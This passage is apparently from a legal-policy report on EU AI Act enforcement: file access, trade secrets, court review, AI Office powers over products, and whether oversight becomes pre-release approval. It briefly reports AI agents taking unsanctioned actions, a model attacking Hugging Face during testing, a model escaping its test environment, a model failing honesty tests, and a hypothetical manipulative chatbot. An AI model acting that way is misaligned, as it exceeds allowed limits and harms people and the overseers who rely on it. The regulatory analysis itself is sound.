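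Suppose the findings in the example compare the provider's filter with a rival's. The provider's outside expert can read the rival's test results. The provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may see only blacked-out pages, and the expert can't ask them about the hidden figures. Within a week of getting access, the expert can request a version that the provider may see, but the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when the provider's defence depends on that version.

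It may also be hard to find suitable experts. Experts who go to work for the provider or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The rule allows such moves, but it may deter people from serving as experts in a field where much of the work is at a few companies.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document even from outside experts if disclosure would do more harm to the company that supplied it than good to the defence. It may also give them only redacted documents when full access would cause disproportionate delay. The right of access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so a provider may never learn whether the panel's members disagreed about an alert.

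### Trade secrets

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects interests including intellectual property, trade secrets, and public and national security, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Authorities may ask only for data they need. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it, and deletion is particularly important for model weights.

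Companies can also slow a case down by claiming confidentiality. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identified trade-secret claims as a problem for enforcement. Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission demand reasons for each document or passage, a redacted version, and a short description of every redaction. If a company doesn't provide these in time, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A provider that marks everything as confidential could therefore lose protection for its real secrets.

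The Commission may decide that it can disclose information a company claims is secret, either because the information isn't secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may order the disclosure in a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. That gives the company a short time to ask a judge to stop the disclosure.

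### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it ends. If a provider never carried out a required evaluation, the period may therefore not have started while the model is still on sale.

The five-year limitation period restarts when the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. Suppose a provider gives a misleading answer on 1 March 2027, and that this counts as a single completed act. The Commission has until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requests access to the model on 1 March 2030 as part of the same investigation, it has until 1 March 2035. A further request in 2034 would extend the deadline only to 1 March 2037, because the total may not exceed ten years. Any time during which the Commission's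 decision is before the EU courts is added to the ten years.

Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment restart this period too.

### The rights that Article 94 adds

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. According to recital 164, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), these rights are a safeguard for cases where the Act's own procedural rights are not enough. A provider facing a fine therefore relies on the more specific 21-day rule, and Article 94 matters most for decisions that have no hearing procedure of their own.

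Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", so it arguably gives a provider the usual 10 working days to object to a decision demanding access to its model. The Commission could reply that advance notice would let the provider prepare the model for the test, but Article 18 makes an exception only for urgency. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners invoked the Charter's right to an effective remedy when it objected that providers could not contest such a demand before complying.

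It is less plausible that the Commission must hold a hearing before every request for information. The Act applies Article 18 "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), and a duty to hear a company before asking it a question would make little sense. The rule on remedies also has to change, because the version on EUR-Lex (2024) requires authorities to explain the remedies under national law, but a company challenges a Commission decision in the EU courts.

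### What the courts can do

The Court of Justice of the European Union consists of two courts. A provider would bring its case to the General Court first and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Article 101(5) gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can replace the Commission's figure with its own. If the Commission fined a provider €300 million for two breaches and the Court accepted only one, the Court could reduce the fine to €180 million. It can also increase a fine, as the General Court did in 2007 when it raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF by about €54,000.

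The Court reviews only the legality of everything else in the decision, including the finding that the provider broke the law. It can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers, but it can't rewrite a restriction or choose a better filter.

The Court also leaves the Commission some room for judgement on complex technical questions, but it still checks the evidence. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice required the evidence to be accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion. In a case about a model, the judges would probably not rerun the tests, but they could annul a measure if the Commission had ignored that the simulated networks in those tests lacked ordinary defences.

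### Which acts a provider can challenge

A provider can challenge an act that changes its legal position, whatever the Commission calls it. In 1981 the Court refused to let IBM challenge the opening of a competition case and the Commission's objections, because these were only steps towards a later decision. The table applies this approach to acts under the AI Act, although no court has yet ruled on any of the acts listed.

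| Act | Can the provider challenge it immediately? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a structured dialogue | Probably not | It imposes no clear duty |
| Opening of proceedings, or preliminary findings | Probably not | They prepare a later decision |
| Request for information | Uncertain | The provider must answer, but Article 91 does not call the request a decision |
| Designation as a systemic-risk model | Probably | It brings additional duties |
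| Decision demanding access to a model | Probably | It imposes a duty with a deadline |
| Measure under Article 93 | Probably | The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply |
| Interim measure | Probably | It can keep the model off the market |
| Decision to disclose a claimed secret | Probably | A later judgment could not make the information secret again |
| Fine | Yes | Article 101(5) provides for review |

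The provider has the better argument on requests for information, though the Commission could tell it to wait and challenge a fine instead.

A provider must file an action for annulment with the General Court within two months and ten days of receiving the decision. If it misses this deadline, it generally can't challenge the decision later in a case about a fine for ignoring it. A provider with serious objections to a request for information should therefore consider suing straight away, even though the Court might reject the case as premature.

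Companies that build on a model find it harder than the model's provider to challenge a Commission decision in court. The Commission addresses its decisions to the provider, so anyone else must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. The maker of a program that summarises patient records, for example, would suffer if the Commission had the model withdrawn, but so would every other business that relied on the model, which makes individual concern difficult to prove.

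### Whether a challenge suspends the decision

A provider that challenges a decision in court must still comply with it unless a judge suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the provider has to show that its case is arguable and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the public interest.

In 2020 the President of the General Court partly suspended a Commission demand for internal documents from Facebook, because the documents were likely to include sensitive personal information about employees. The suspension lasted until the two sides had a safer way to examine the documents. A provider ordered to hand over its model's weights could make a similar argument, since nobody can undo a leak. A provider ordered to withdraw a model would find it harder to get a suspension, because judges rarely treat lost income as irreparable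 unless it threatens the company's survival.

Fines are easier to postpone. Under the EU's financial rules, a company that challenges a fine must either pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. If it provides a guarantee, it doesn't have to pay until the courts have ruled.

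## The separate powers over products built on the provider's own model

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell chatbots and other products built on their own models. The AI Office supervises those products too, under powers that the Omnibus rewrote in July 2026. It can search a company's EU offices and impose daily penalties, neither of which it can do under the model rules. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act's rules for products, and so far few of those rules apply to an ordinary chatbot.

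### Which products the AI Office supervises

The original Article 75, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, covered a product only if the same provider had developed both the product and its model. This left doubt about groups that develop the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of product:

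- products built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in its group
- AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or is itself one. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Rijo names Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among the platforms affected. The Office would supervise a platform's AI system no matter whose model it uses, including a huge marketplace's shopping assistant that runs on another company's model. Under a recital of the Omnibus, the Office is expected to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires from platforms.

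National authorities keep their powers over some products that a provider built on its own model. These include medical devices, toys and other goods covered by EU product-safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure or courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. The exceptions do not apply to AI in a very large platform.

The Office also supervises a company that uses one of these products, but only if that company belongs to the provider's group. If an unrelated employer uses the provider's chatbot to sort job applications, a national authority supervises the employer. A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

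### Which rules apply to a chatbot and which to its model

Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model also offers a chatbot built on it.

| Rule | Applies to | From |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data (Article 53) | Model | 2 August 2025 |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Model | 2 August 2025 |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring (Article 5) | Chatbot | 2 February 2025 |
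| Bans on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Chatbot | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable form (Article 50) | Chatbot | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 if it was on the market before August |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment (Chapter III) | Chatbot, if the provider intends it for such a use | 2 December 2027 |

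The ban on intimate images shows how the two levels differ. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by designing a product to produce such images, or by offering one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without adequate safeguards. A product's capability to produce them is not enough on its own. A model provider's own chatbot could therefore be illegal while a rival's, built on the same model but with better filters, is lawful.

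### The two sets of powers

The right-hand column follows the text of the European Union's Omnibus and the provisions it refers to.

| Subject | Powers over models | Powers over products |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The provider must answer | The company may ignore a simple request but must answer a request by decision |
| Access | API, weights, source code and employee-level access | Access to the product and explanations of it; source code of high-risk products under stricter conditions |
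| Inspection of premises | None | Business premises in the EU |
| Preserving evidence | No express power | The Office can order a company to keep data and documents |
| Commitments | Binding, but with no express fine for breaking them | Binding, with fines and daily penalties for breaking them |
| Interim measures | An express power, with a disputed legal basis | No separate power, but the Office can order urgent corrective action |
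| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches; 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 1% or €7.5 million for bad information |
| Daily penalties | Probably none | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Enforcement costs | No rule | The Office can recover them in full from a company that broke the rules |
| Publication | No general duty to publish measures or commitments | The Office must publish commitments and findings of non-compliance, with the company's name |

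A simple request under Article 75a must state that the company is not obliged to reply, so the company can tell it apart from an Article 91 request even if both have the same title.

During an inspection, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can enter a company's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco. They may examine data "irrespective of the medium", so they could probably read a file stored on an American server if the Dublin staff can open it. If the company resists, the national authority must help, using the police if needed. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether it is necessary.

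The Office might find evidence about the model during such a search. Article 75a limits the use of collected information to the purposes of "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the chapter on models. If officials looking into unlabelled images came across a report of a failed safety test, the Office could probably follow it up, but it couldn't use the images as a pretext to look for the report. In its 2015 *Deutsche Bahn* judgment, the Court of Justice annulled two later inspections of the German railway company because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first inspection.

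The Omnibus lets the Office use the measures in Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which include keeping a product off the market, withdrawing it and recalling it. The Omnibus has no article on interim measures for products, but in urgent cases the Office can act first and hear the company afterwards. It must tell the national authority before it restricts or withdraws a product, but does not need that authority's consent. As a last resort against a serious risk, the Market Surveillance Regulation allows an authority to have internet companies restrict access to a website. This could help against a chatbot whose provider has no assets in the EU.

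Daily penalties make it expensive to keep refusing to comply. A company with a turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day on average, so its maximum penalty is about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million over 30 days. After 220 days the total would exceed €600 million, its maximum fine for most breaches. The Office can use these penalties to enforce an inspection, a request by decision, a corrective order or a commitment.

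The limit is carelessly worded. It is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which, read literally, could allow a penalty of €1 billion a day in this example. "Average daily" must apply to turnover too, since a daily penalty of 5% of annual turnover could hardly be proportionate.

These powers also have a firmer legal basis than the interim measures against models, because the legislators wrote the main powers into the Act itself. A working paper from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, had described a plan to specify the Commission's enforcement measures in an implementing act instead. During the negotiations, the governments consolidated the Office's powers and added guarantees of due process, according to MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes*.

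### Products that need approval before sale

The final Omnibus kept the Commission's proposal to make it responsible for some checks before a product goes on sale. Under Article 75(1e), a product needs such a check if:

- the AI Office supervises it under Article 75(1)
- it is high-risk
- Article 43 requires an outside body to assess it.

The last condition rules out nearly all products, because providers of most high-risk products in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, assess their own. According to a recital of the Omnibus, only biometric systems on this list currently need outside assessment. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric data or recognise their emotions. Their provider can still choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. It needs an outside assessment if these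 do not exist or if it has applied them only in part.

An ordinary chatbot therefore needs no approval, and neither does one that guesses a customer's mood from typed messages, because the text is not biometric data. If the provider adds a feature that detects anger or anxiety in a customer's voice, the chatbot becomes an emotion recognition system. Without standards to follow, the provider would need an outside assessment before selling the chatbot. If the provider sold a version for sorting job applications, the provider would carry out the assessment itself.

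Article 75(1e) may also apply to some medical devices and other regulated goods that need outside assessment, because the exception that leaves them to national authorities doesn't cover AI in very large platforms. For example, Article 75(1e) could apply to a search engine's symptom checker if it counted as a high-risk medical device. The text allows this, though the legislators may not have intended it.

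To get approval, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the assessment to a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under the Act. The Commission's non-binding summary says that the AI Office "may" use such a body, but the law says "shall", so AI Office staff will not normally do the assessment themselves. The notified body, which the provider pays, examines the provider's documentation and quality management. If nothing else is enough to verify compliance, it can also examine the trained model, including its parameters.

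The provider can't put the product on sale without a certificate from the notified body, so this is pre-market approval. The approval covers only the product. The provider may already have released the underlying model, and other companies may be building on it.

The requirement begins in practice on 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to biometric systems. Products already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that launches its voice feature for private companies in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without an assessment. The rules start to apply to medical devices and other regulated goods on 2 August 2028.

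### The draft rules for proceedings

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation for proceedings over products. It covers access to the file, business secrets and limitation periods. The Commission accepted comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the regulation by the end of the year.

Article 75d already entitles a company to see the file through "negotiated disclosure". The company and the Office try to agree on who may see which documents, and the Office decides if they can't. According to Rijo, the draft would give companies access only through outside advisers.

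As with models, the Office has five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to the same total of ten years.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (19 November 2026) broadly supports the draft's limitation rules and its safeguards for file access. It makes two criticisms, one about equal treatment on time limits and the other about the protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

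Protecting informants matters in a small industry. Even with the name blacked out, a former employee's account of a skipped test might reveal who wrote it, because only a few people knew about the test. Companies could also be at a disadvantage if only they had to meet strict deadlines.

### When the AI Office would choose this route

The AI Office has to use the product rules when the breach is in the product. If the provider's chatbot doesn't mark its images as AI-generated, the model may still comply with every rule in Chapter V. The Office could then order the provider to fix the marking without affecting other companies that use the model.

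The AI Office would need the model rules to act on a danger such as the hacking ability in the earlier example. A chatbot doesn't break the transparency rules by being good at hacking, and its provider has no high-risk duties unless it intends the chatbot for a high-risk use. Withdrawing the chatbot would also leave the model available to other companies through the provider's API, while a measure against the model could stop those sales too.

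A single case can involve both the product and the model. Suppose a chatbot built on the provider's own model manipulates users into harmful decisions, and staff say the provider hid test results showing that the model tends to do this. The chatbot may be breaking the ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5, and the provider may have breached its duty to assess the model's risks. The AI Office could inspect the provider's EU offices to investigate the chatbot while testing the model under Article 92. It would have to limit the inspection to the suspected manipulation. Any fines would have to be proportionate and could not punish the company twice for the same offence.

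The AI Office has been able to enforce the bans in Article 5 since 2 August 2026, when its powers over models also began, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Public reports up to early December mention no investigation of a product under Article 75a.

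## How close the regime comes to approval before release

Under the Act's rules for models, a provider can release a model without permission, and the release goes ahead if the Commission does nothing. Some industry groups still worry that the Commission's powers to examine models will turn into control over releases. Researchers and campaigners complain instead that the AI Office will usually act only after the damage is done. The Hungarian government wants EU experts to be able to stop a dangerous model while a company is still developing it.

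### Five questions for five regimes

The table compares the Act with testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, California's SB 53, and two older EU regimes that do require approval. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

| Regime | Must an authority say yes first? | Is there a standstill? | Who must prove what? | Can the authority stop a release in advance? | Who decides what risk is acceptable? |
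|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | No | No | The provider must show that it complies; the Commission must justify any measure | Yes, by a restriction or an urgent order, though the urgent order's legal basis is open to challenge | Mainly the provider; the Commission can contest its judgement |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing by agreement | No | No | Neither side has to prove anything | No | The developer |
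| California's SB 53 | No | No | The developer must publish its assessment; the state must prove a violation | The law gives no such power | The developer, in a framework that it publishes |
| EU merger control | Yes, but silence counts as yes once the deadline passes | Yes | The Commission must show that the merger would significantly impede competition | Yes | The merger regulation, as the Commission and the courts apply it |
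| EU medicines authorisation | Yes | Yes, until the authority decides | The company must show quality, safety and efficacy | Yes, by refusing authorisation | EU law and the regulators, who weigh benefits against risks |

The clearest difference is what happens if the authority does not respond. A medicine stays off the market. Merging companies may go ahead once the deadline passes, normally 25 working days for a first review and up to 90 more for an in-depth one. A model provider can release its model whenever it chooses.

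The UK's AI Security Institute often tests models before release but cannot stop a release, whereas the EU AI Office probably can but may see no test results until release day. Voluntary testing can still reveal serious problems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the institute recorded 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

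California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, whereas in the EU the full Model Report goes to the AI Office. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the EU Act is unclear about. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

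Schwab and colleagues looked at 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI company of their own, including the EU, and found that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied had the power to act on their own findings.

A model provider must show that it complies with the Act, but it can sell the model before the Commission has looked at the evidence, and the Commission must justify any restriction it imposes. Missing evidence gives the Commission a reason to ask questions, whereas it would keep a medicine off the market. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, therefore fits medicines regulation better than it fits the Act.

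### How contact with the AI Office could become approval

The slippery-slope objection is that giving the AI Office access to models could turn into a need for its approval in practice. A provider would let the Office see its model, documents or staff, and officials would comment on what they found. Because the Commission can also fine the provider or stop a release, the provider's lawyers would treat the comments as conditions and start asking whether the Office was satisfied. Eventually the provider would hold back each release until it heard that the Office had no objection, even though the law required no approval. It would also lack the fixed deadline that merging companies have, and the formal decision that merging companies and drug makers can challenge in court.

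Industry groups have raised parts of this concern. CCIA Europe objected to interim measures, BSA to treating evaluation as a power to intervene, and AI & Partners to the terms of access. The full argument goes further than these three objections.

American officials seem to have seen the same risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, cited a US government review. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) notes that this review is voluntary and explicitly not preclearance. Such a disclaimer makes it harder for a company to present a review as approval, or for an official to treat it that way.

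### From access to comments

There is good evidence that the AI Office uses its contacts with providers to tell them what it expects. It has held compliance dialogues with them since 2025. When the Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it added guidance on how companies should arrange external evaluations, according to Virkkunen in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions. Mätzler, who advises providers, reads the requests as a sign of what the Office expects from them.

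Guidance on how to evaluate models is very different from an opinion on whether a company should release a particular model. Such guidance resembles the guidelines that regulators routinely publish, and companies generally want more of it. Public sources describe no case in which the AI Office gave an opinion on a particular release. The EU's best-documented access to strong models in 2026 was ENISA's, and it came after their release.

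Embedded evaluators could bring the regime closer to approval before release. The European Commission's call for experts lists "pre-notice about new training methods" among the things they might receive. If they also reported to the AI Office, officials could learn about a model's weaknesses months before its launch and would probably raise them with the company. That would often be good, since flaws are easiest to fix before release. But this is a forecast, because the Office is still collecting opinions on embedded evaluation, and the evaluators would come from outside the company and, in most versions of the idea, outside the regulator too.

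### From comments to clearance

Companies have some reason to want the AI Office's informal approval, since taking part in its dialogues may look like a way to avoid a formal request. Christoph sees a precedent in the Digital Services Act. He says platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality changed their behaviour once they saw the Commission ask questions and publish preliminary findings, even though the early cases led to no fines in the first year. He gives no figures for how much they changed.

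EU competition law once had something close to the informal clearance that critics fear. Under a 1962 regulation, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement with a rival and ask for an exemption from the ban on restrictive agreements. The Commission could not keep up with the notifications, so it closed many cases with a "comfort letter", an informal note that it saw no reason to act. The letters did not bind national courts, but companies relied on them until the EU abolished the notification system in 2004.

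Companies that notified agreements to the Commission had a strong incentive that AI providers lack, because only the Commission could grant an exemption and notification gave them some protection against fines. A provider that notifies a model under Article 52 gets no such protection, and a friendly meeting with the AI Office does not stop the Commission from fining it later. The provider might still want a written assurance, since EU law sometimes protects a company that relied on a precise and unconditional promise from an authority, but a careful official would avoid making such a promise.

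The power to stop a release gives officials' comments more weight. If an official says that a planned launch worries the Office, the company knows that an interim measure could follow. But such an order requires an apparent infringement, not just unease about a model, and a company with good lawyers will know this. The threat is therefore most credible when the company has probably broken the law, in which case it is hard to object to the pressure.

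Virkkunen has come closest to telling companies what not to release. According to cash.ch, she said she thought a company should naturally not put a system on the market if it describes that system as very dangerous. She was responding to warnings from people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity, and added that these warnings could be part of their marketing.

Her remark was an opinion that cited no article of the Act, and it is stricter than the law. A provider may sell a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and signatories of the Code judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. She also did not say that the company should ask the Commission first. If companies took her words as a rule, the most likely result would be fewer public warnings, since a provider could avoid the problem by describing its model as merely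 "capable".

The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the developer of a dangerous model does not currently need the Commission's approval. According to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, OpenAI placed the model above its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then released it to paying customers and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted defenders. Reports up to early December mention no EU order against the release, though nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission knows what they said to each other in private.

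### Delayed launches and the reasons for them

OpenAI delayed one model launch and cancelled another in 2026, and the public explanations do not involve the AI Office. The company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did badly in internal safety tests, including some on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Free Press Journal reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra came out several weeks late because OpenAI was rebuilding its safety tools after the attack on Hugging Face.

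*OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, claims that GPT-6 Astra "didn't reach Europe at all" at launch, but its complaint is that OpenAI offered no option to keep customers' data in the EU. The lack of that option can put off a European bank or hospital, but it would not show that OpenAI was waiting for the AI Office.

The better evidence for the objection comes from data protection law. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission complained that it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard a month later, with changes, and promised the regulator a further report. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after talks with the same regulator, and said it could not launch its AI assistant in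 Europe for the time being. Meta launched the assistant there in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that handles images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Neither Google nor Meta needed a licence to launch its chatbot, but both changed their plans after a regulator raised concerns. Companies can therefore end up waiting for an authority that has no formal power of approval. The conditions were similar to those under the AI Act, with broad legal duties, confidential talks and a power to intervene. But companies had already seen Italy's data protection authority use its power to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there, only a few months before Google delayed Bard. The AI Office, by contrast, has not publicly stopped any model. If it does, other companies will probably take later comments from its staff more seriously than they do now.

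Whether a company delays a launch only in the EU also depends on what the law makes it change. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. The first, which they attribute to Christoph, is that a company can usually sell the same model everywhere and add extra documents for Europe, although this may not hold for the strongest models. A provider would then have little reason to hold a model back from Europe while it finishes the documents. The second is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will adopt them worldwide. EU pressure could then delay a launch everywhere, and comparing American and European release dates would not reveal the delay.

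People who make the slippery-slope argument have good evidence that the AI Office gives general guidance, and a precedent from data protection law for companies waiting. But it is still conjecture that comments on a particular model turn into a clearance its developer needs, and there is no publicly known case under the AI Act in which access led to a delayed launch. The Commission's defenders can't dismiss the argument merely by pointing out that the Act requires no approval, because data protection law did not require any either. A developer saying it was waiting for feedback from the AI Office would be strong evidence for the argument, as would a pattern of Model Reports arriving weeks before release, since the Code asks for them only on the day of release.

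### Whether the powers come too late

Critics on the other side think the AI Office has too little influence over releases. Constantin notes that Europe has no check before release. In the earlier example of a model with hidden hacking abilities, the restriction took effect almost nine months after the launch, and criminals could have used the model throughout that time.

The Commission's public warnings tend to describe what happens after a launch. *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*, published by krone.at, reports that companies face fines if they market models without adequate safeguards. Speaking in Dublin, Virkkunen warned that companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing. At the same conference, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that recent incidents had been limited because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that this could change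 in the next year or the years after. If he is right, fining a company after a release will be much less effective than stopping the release.

The worst incidents of 2026 happened before release, while companies were testing their models. Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment. The incidents also expose a limit of requiring approval before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and keeping an unreleased model off the market would not have stopped it from taking part. To prevent such an attack, an authority would need powers over how companies develop and test their models.

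Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a related objection in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. An agent that plans its own work and uses other software can behave differently in each setting, so they doubt that occasional checks by a regulator are enough. This objection counts against both the present rules and heavy reliance on a single approval. A model could pass every test on 1 October and become much more dangerous in December, when a customer connects it to a bank's payment system.

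Another complaint is that companies largely set their own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety testing involves decisions as well as measurements. Someone has to choose what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers make these choices, she writes, but do not have to disclose them as choices. If a company tests a model for two weeks, finds nothing and stops, its report may describe the tests accurately without explaining why two weeks was enough.

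She proposes a public taxonomy of such decisions, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. It would help the AI Office compare companies and would cost far less than an approval regime, but it would not stop a company from making a bad decision and openly explaining it. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more generally that the limits on AI agents will be weak because providers have so much discretion and industry has so much influence over standards.

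The best reply to this criticism is that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own tests. This shows that self-assessment can stop a valuable product, but not that it will do so reliably. OpenAI had just had a very public security failure, and another company might have judged the same results acceptable.

The third problem is that the AI Office has few enforcement staff. Christoph adds that outside evaluators qualified to test the strongest models are even scarcer. Virkkunen seems to accept part of this criticism. According to TVN24, she told journalists that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that good evaluations need expertise and enough time.

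The Commission also has to be willing to use its powers against American companies. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another EU law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy researcher Anton Leicht considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. He thinks countries outside the United States and China would achieve more by regulating how people use AI models.

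Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask for information. That looks slow given the summer's incidents, though it is early to call it a failure. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

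The law allows the Commission to act before release, but a power to stop a release is of little use if the Commission gets the evidence only on release day. The critics' charge that the powers come too late is therefore stronger as a complaint about information and staff than as one about legal authority.

### Proposals for real approval

Proposals to license frontier models are older than the Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. In December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* for approval stages modelled on American medicines regulation, with the burden of proof on developers.

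In November 2023, while the Act was under negotiation, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind AI products and wanted codes of conduct instead. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and that untested rules could hold back European companies. The final Act includes binding duties for models, but it leaves the decision to release with the provider.

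Altman later changed his mind, telling the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His company would have to apply for that approval, so he has an obvious interest in opposing it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had rejected licensing in 2023 for other reasons. They expected the cost of training capable models to keep falling, which would make licensing hard to enforce, and they thought it would concentrate the market in a few companies.

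In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that the comparison with medicines fits badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody can list all the harms in advance, and responsibility is spread across many companies. They did not rule out approval before release, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could make it more practical.

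Requiring approval in the EU would immediately raise the problem of defining the product. Under the Commission's guidelines, every version a provider develops from the same pre-training run is the same model. If one approval covered all of them, a company could win approval for a limited first version and then train it to do much more. If each version needed its own approval, the AI Office would have to review a stream of routine updates, including security fixes that should not wait.

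Approval would also require many more staff. If ten companies each released three systemic-risk models a year, and the AI Office tested each model for the four risks that the Code always covers, it would have to run 120 tests a year. On the earlier assumption that ten people can carry out eight tests a year, the Office would need 150 people for testing alone, more than its entire staff in August 2026. Critics who say the Office is too small to use its present powers would need to explain how it could handle approvals, because a shortage of staff would then block safe models as well as dangerous ones.

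Medicines regulators avoid some of this work because drug companies run the clinical trials and pay fees, while the regulator mainly examines the results. The AI Office could examine Model Reports in the same way, but it would then depend heavily on AI companies' own tests, which many critics already object to.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward. For a model that runs only on the provider's servers, the power to restrict it quickly and reliably might provide much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks.

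A short standstill would be a more modest change. Providers could be required to send the AI Office a complete Model Report 30 days before release, and could then release the model unless the Commission objected. The Office would not have to approve anything, so it could not block a model indefinitely by failing to respond. But it would have time to read the evidence while it could still prevent a release. The drawback would be a month's delay for every model, including those that turned out to be harmless, and urgent security fixes would need an exception.

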